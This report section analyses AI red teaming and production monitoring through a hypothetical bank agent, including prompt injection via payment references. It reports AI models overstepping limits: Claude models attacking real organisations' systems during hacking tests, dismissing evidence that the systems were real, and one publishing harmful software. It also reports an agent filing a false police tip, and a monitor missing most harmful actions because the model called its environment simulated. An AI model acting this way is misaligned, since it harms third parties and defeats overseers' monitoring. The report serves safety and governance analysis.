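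Public tests now exist for all four risks, but coverage remains uneven, and Emmerson and colleagues do not present their index as a measure of legal compliance. Manipulation is particularly hard to test this way. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items preserved the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. In a survey of 21 users, only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent, so a bank that chose its supplier by the grade could easily overestimate what it shows.

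### What a test of the model misses

Even perfect benchmarks for the rented model would miss most of the bank's problems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems, users and organisations around them. The table applies this argument to three failures at the bank.

| Failure | What a test of the model alone would show | What could expose the failure |
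|---|---|---|
| Tool: a late confirmation leads to a double payment | Sensible answers about payments | Delaying confirmations in a copy of the whole service |
| Permission: the agent can send money while summarising payments | Perhaps that the model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, but not that this could cost a customer £500 | Listing what the agent may do during each task |
| Organisation: nobody opens an alert for 18 days | Nothing | Triggering an alert without warning and timing the response |

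Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels, the model and the whole system. The system-level work has seven stages, from the first idea through design and deployment to retirement. At the start, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it looks for ways the parts could interact badly. Majumdar and colleagues compare this kind of red teaming to a shared exercise in critical thinking, and they object to the common practice of waiting until a product exists and then trying to break it.

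At the design stage, the bank might benefit most from asking why an agent that is summarising payments can also make them. If the software gave the agent its payment tool only after a customer asked for a transfer, an instruction hidden in a payment reference could not move money during a summary. This would help the bank more than another 3,000 attempts to trick the model, because the protection would not depend on guessing the thief's wording.

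The makeup of the testing team also affects which problems it finds. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing takes place in English, and that many red teamers know little about law, ethics or other cultures. An English-speaking team of engineers could easily miss a problem that affects only customers who write to the agent in Polish.

They argue from the history of red teaming in the armed forces and computer security, and they present no experiment comparing broad exercises with narrow ones. Testing the model alone also has advantages, because other testers can repeat it more easily and any repair reaches every bank that rents the model. But no developer can test a bank's permissions or its neglected mailbox, so the bank has to test those itself.

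NIST and CSET already recommend testing a system in its setting. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' view that the failure to consider how people set up and use models is a problem of adoption. Tests of several agents together are less developed. Most assessments cover one model on its own, although customers may soon send their own AI agents to deal with the bank's. Each agent might behave correctly by itself, yet both could retry the same delayed payment.

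### When the test itself does harm

A realistic test of a capable agent can be dangerous. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking used in the public versions.

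Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found the fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity and found no other cases as serious. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

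The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that outside systems then installed. Anthropic later reran parts of this test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Nothing in Anthropic's tests before release had suggested misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on accepting limits and one without. The version without it behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version, which staff found easier to use, and now considers leaving out the training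 a mistake. Evidently, two versions can score almost the same on a test and still differ more in behaviour that the test doesn't cover.

Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models look safer, though a third is still a high rate. The figures are hard to interpret because the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in every harmful run, and because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

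Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The problem with containment therefore seems to be more that known practices aren't followed than that developers don't know what to do. The most specific rules now come from the companies involved. OpenAI has banned internet access during frontier training, and Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the hacking safeguards.

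The general frameworks give less direct help. NIST advises starting with simulations, but these tests were supposed to be simulations. The help from ISO/IEC 42001 would depend largely on whether an organisation counted its own tests as a source of risk in its risk assessment. Developers that follow the EU Code must track and report serious incidents even before release, but they do so only after the harm has occurred.

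Requiring complete isolation for every test has drawbacks, because some abilities are hard to measure without a live connection and an obviously sealed environment may be easier for a model to recognise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given it internet access. A sensible rule might be to isolate tests by default and, when a test needs the internet, to require a named person's approval, live monitoring and a rehearsed way of stopping the run.

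The monitoring would need testing too. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential information.

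The bank's tests pose the same risk on a smaller scale. If the engineers ran their 2,000 delayed transfers on a copy of the agent still connected to the live payment system, the copy could send real customers' money. Before each session, an engineer should try to send a penny from the test copy to a real account and check that it doesn't arrive.

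## Where guidance on production monitoring is thin

However well the bank tests its customer-service agent, some failures will appear only in real use, and guidance on finding them is less developed than guidance on testing. For example, MANAGE 4.1 in NIST's framework calls for a monitoring plan, but the bank has to decide how many conversations to check and how soon. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, also known as NIST AI 800-4) collects practitioners' accounts of what makes monitoring difficult, but doesn't tell organisations how to solve these problems. NIST says in its March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, that it is still considering how best to support people who monitor AI systems.

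### How NIST collected the problems

Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The first two workshops had 33 federal staff and 26 outside participants, and the third had 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues report a total of over 250, but the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

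They also reviewed 87 papers. They started with 23 and found the rest through citations, further searches and attendees' suggestions. Each paper had to describe monitoring in real use or advance the science of measuring AI systems after release. Reviewers then labelled individual statements by subject and looked for patterns, a method called thematic coding. They drafted their categories from the first 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised them after feedback from the workshops.

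The table gives the six categories that resulted. Its last column adds an illustrative signal for the bank's agent.

| Category | What an organisation monitors | A signal the bank could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Double payments a month, against the two it expects |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Share of payment confirmations that arrive over 30 seconds late |
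| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Share of customers who press "yes" within two seconds of a confirmation request |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Payments the agent makes when the customer asked only for a summary |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of disputes the bank settles within the legal time limit |
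| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Fraud losses per 1,000 customers over 75, compared with younger customers |

A bank that monitored only the first two categories could miss the gang that coaches elderly customers, because the agent and the payment system would both be working normally. The bank would need the last signal, or perhaps the third, to detect the problem.

Operations and compliance received less attention than the other categories, both at the workshops and in the literature. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, given how many problems practitioners raised.

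These shares are weak evidence for that explanation, though it is plausible. Rao and colleagues counted individual comments from the workshops, but for the literature they counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt, so a paper that mentions security once counts as much as one devoted to it. The mix of attendees also affected the result. More than half of those at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and only about a quarter as deployers or distributors of AI systems.

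The share for operations may also be small because attendees have fewer unsolved problems there. Software engineers were already adopting common routines for monitoring operations by 2008. None of the counts show how much monitoring organisations do.

### What makes monitoring hard

Many attendees said they had no standards to monitor against. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Others were unsure what to measure, or what to do after finding an anomaly.

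Several of these complaints stem from the difficulty of knowing whether an answer was right. The bank's payment records show when the agent has paid twice, but no record shows when it has wrongly told an executor that she needs a court document. A specialist would have to read the conversation to find out. Rao and colleagues cite research that such checks are often late, expensive or impossible. Without such checks, the bank can't set a baseline for the agent's advice or tell when its quality is getting worse.

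Poor visibility between the developer and the bank causes a different problem. Suppose the developer rents the same model to 40 banks, and a thief uses instructions in payment references to steal £500 from one customer at each. Each bank sees one disputed payment, which isn't unusual. Somebody with all 40 records would recognise an attack, but the developer doesn't receive the disputes, and the banks don't see one another's. According to Rao and colleagues, developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a developer's privacy promises to business customers may also prevent it from sharing them.

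Incident reporting could fill part of this gap, but it is also immature. There is no central body to receive reports, and public incident databases each use their own criteria. Attendees didn't know where to report odd behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also thought current efforts depend too much on news coverage, which is unlikely to include small incidents such as a £500 theft.

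Frequent model updates can make the bank's figures out of date before they are useful. The bank expects two double payments a month, or one per version if the developer updates the model every two weeks. If a new version doubled that rate, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of no double payments before the next update. Live monitoring therefore can't replace rerunning the delayed-transfer tests on each version.

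Incentives to monitor are weak because monitoring costs money and often reveals problems. Attendees said that customers won't necessarily pay for monitoring features and that companies have little reason to report incidents. Competition also encourages companies to release products quickly. Internal procedures can be an obstacle too, and one attendee complained of waiting months for permission to run a low-risk field study. Even a willing organisation may measure what is easy to measure, which Rao and colleagues call the streetlight effect. The bank, for example, counts double payments partly because its software already records them, but it has no similar record of customers who believed a wrong answer.

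Human review is also expensive. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a day. If a trained reviewer needs two minutes to read one, the bank would need about 83 reviewers working eight-hour days to read them all. Software can do some of this work, but monitoring large models takes a lot of computing power, especially when an agent works on long tasks. Attendees also found it hard to hire people who knew which signals mattered.

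### Who monitors, what, why and how

Rao and colleagues also list questions that practitioners have not agreed on. Attendees asked who should monitor AI systems and, if they found something, "who can act on it?" The bank and the developer have to share the monitoring of the bank's agent, because only the bank can count disputes and the developer is better placed to notice the same attack at several banks. Outside evaluators could check both, but attendees said that third-party evaluations are often one-off. The bank could settle much of this in its contract with the developer by naming who watches each signal, who must be told about a problem and who may switch the agent off.

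Attendees asked whether risk or the particular use should determine what to monitor. Risk tiers give banks a partial answer, but they help less with ordinary products that have acquired AI features. If a bank's email program starts suggesting replies, somebody has to decide whether that small change needs monitoring.

Attendees also asked why organisations monitor, and how monitoring differs from an audit. In the bank's case, monitoring should set off the double-payment alert, and an auditor would check that somebody read it. An audit can't replace monitoring, because an auditor who visits once a year can't stop a theft.

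How to monitor depends partly on which measures still work after release. The bank can calculate the rate of double payments per late confirmation both in its tests and in live use. It can't do the same with a red team's success rate, because the red team made a known 60 attempts, but the bank doesn't know how many thieves are trying the same thing. Attendees also wanted to know how to combine automated checks with human ones. Having one language model judge another's work is much cheaper than hiring 83 reviewers, but people still need to check a sample of its verdicts, including conversations it has passed as harmless.

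### How sampling delays detection

Attendees also asked what the right cadence for monitoring is, and whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. Rao and colleagues don't give an answer, but an organisation can calculate how long it would take to notice a given problem.

Suppose the agent sometimes wrongly tells fraud victims that they can't claim a refund. They believe it and don't complain, so the bank can discover the error only by reading conversations. The error occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, or twice a day. Staff read a random share of each day's conversations and recognise the error whenever they see it.

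If N is the number of conversations a day, p the rate of the error and f the share of conversations that staff read, staff find N × p × f cases a day on average. The average wait for the first case is 1/(N × p × f) days. For a 95% chance of finding one, the bank must allow about three times as long.

| Share of conversations read | Reviewers needed | Average wait | 95% chance of finding a case within | Average number of customers misled by then |
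|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83 | Half a day | 1.5 days | 1 |
| 10% | 8 or 9 | 5 days | 15 days | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 days | 150 days | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1, for 40 minutes a day | 500 days | About 4 years | 1,000 |

The last column depends only on the share that staff read. With a 1% sample, the agent misleads about 100 customers on average before staff find the first case, whether the error happens twice a day or twice a year. A bank might accept that for a mistake it can easily correct, but not for one that costs each customer £500.

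These estimates of the wait are also optimistic. If staff read each month's sample only at the end of the month, the wait grows by 15 days on average. Staff may also dismiss a single wrong answer as a fluke. If they investigate only after the third, the average wait with a 1% sample rises from 50 days to 150.

The bank can catch many more wrong answers without hiring anyone by choosing which conversations to read. Suppose software picks out the 2% that mention fraud or refunds, and these 400 conversations a day contain 90% of the wrong answers. One reviewer can read half of them, the same workload as a 1% random sample. She then sees 45% of the wrong answers, and the average wait before she finds one falls from 50 days to just over one day. The software can only look for problems that somebody has already thought of, so the bank should still read some conversations at random to find others.

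### The false police tip

An incident in 2026 shows how long detection can take even when a company has the relevant records. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on one of these, a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a form saying it might have information. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms.

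Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police department's system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

This was a test on live websites, not a customer product, but the same kind of delay could easily happen in production. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that Anthropic had started reviewing old test transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones until last. Reading the most dangerous records first makes sense, but a task on random web pages is hard to classify in advance because its risk depends on which pages come up. Reading a small random sample from the low-risk group at the start would have given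 Anthropic some chance of finding the problem sooner.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, but a harmless first event can still be a useful warning. Citing other press reports, Novaknown adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 19 visa applications through a US State Department form in August, while the tip was still undiscovered. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. If Anthropic had found the tip in July, it might have restricted form submissions before August.

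Companies can't rely on the people affected to raise the alarm. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents dating back to April, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the activity (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

Reporting deadlines in the EU Code start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a similar deadline could have shortened only the last nine of the 81 days. Anthropic's main response was preventive. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes a repeat less likely but doesn't mean that staff will read the records of other tests any sooner.

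Reading records promptly helps only if the monitoring covers the right activity. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered.

### Privacy, and the case for flexibility

The bank has good reasons not to read everything customers tell the agent. They write about debts, divorces and deaths in the family, and few would expect a stranger to read it. Workshop attendees worried about how to make a system transparent without invading users' privacy. Removing names may not be enough. According to research that Rao and colleagues reviewed, times and details of activity can still identify people, and automatic detectors miss much sensitive material.

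This is a strong objection to reading every conversation or sending full transcripts to the developer, but it matters less for simple counts. Of the six signals suggested for the bank, only the security one depends on what a customer wrote, and software could check that without showing the text to staff. The others come from payment, timing and dispute records, most of which the bank would keep anyway. It should still limit who can see customers' ages alongside their losses.

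Protecting customers' privacy slows the detection of errors that appear only in the text of conversations. If the bank halves its random sample, the agent will mislead twice as many customers on average before anybody notices. Reading selected conversations eases this conflict, since a reviewer sees 200 a day instead of 20,000, but software still has to scan the rest. Customers may reasonably object to the scanning too, so the bank should tell them about it.

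There is also a case for letting each organisation decide how often to monitor. Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that monitoring depends on how a system is used. Daily checks would be wasteful for a system that sorts letters, but an agent that moves money would need checking far more often than once a month. Some of the researchers they cite predict that standards written today will be inadequate within a year. A fixed interval can also lead staff to put meeting the schedule ahead of doing better work, as Anthropic found with its three-monthly assessments.

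These are good reasons not to impose one interval on everybody, but a framework could require each organisation to state the longest delay it will accept and show that its monitoring can meet that limit. The bank doesn't know in advance how often the agent will make a particular mistake, so it would choose the lowest rate it cares about. If that is 1 in 10,000 and the bank wants an average delay of no more than five days, it has to read 10% of conversations at random or find a better way to select them. If it can do neither, it could stop the agent from discussing refunds and send those customers to staff.

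The acceptable delay could also change with events. Attendees asked whether checks should be timed by the calendar, by events or by both, and the bank should probably use both. It might read 10% of conversations for the first week after each model update, when new faults are most likely, and 1% after that. An auditor or examiner could then check whether the bank did the extra reading after the last update, which is much easier than judging whether it monitors its agent "regularly".
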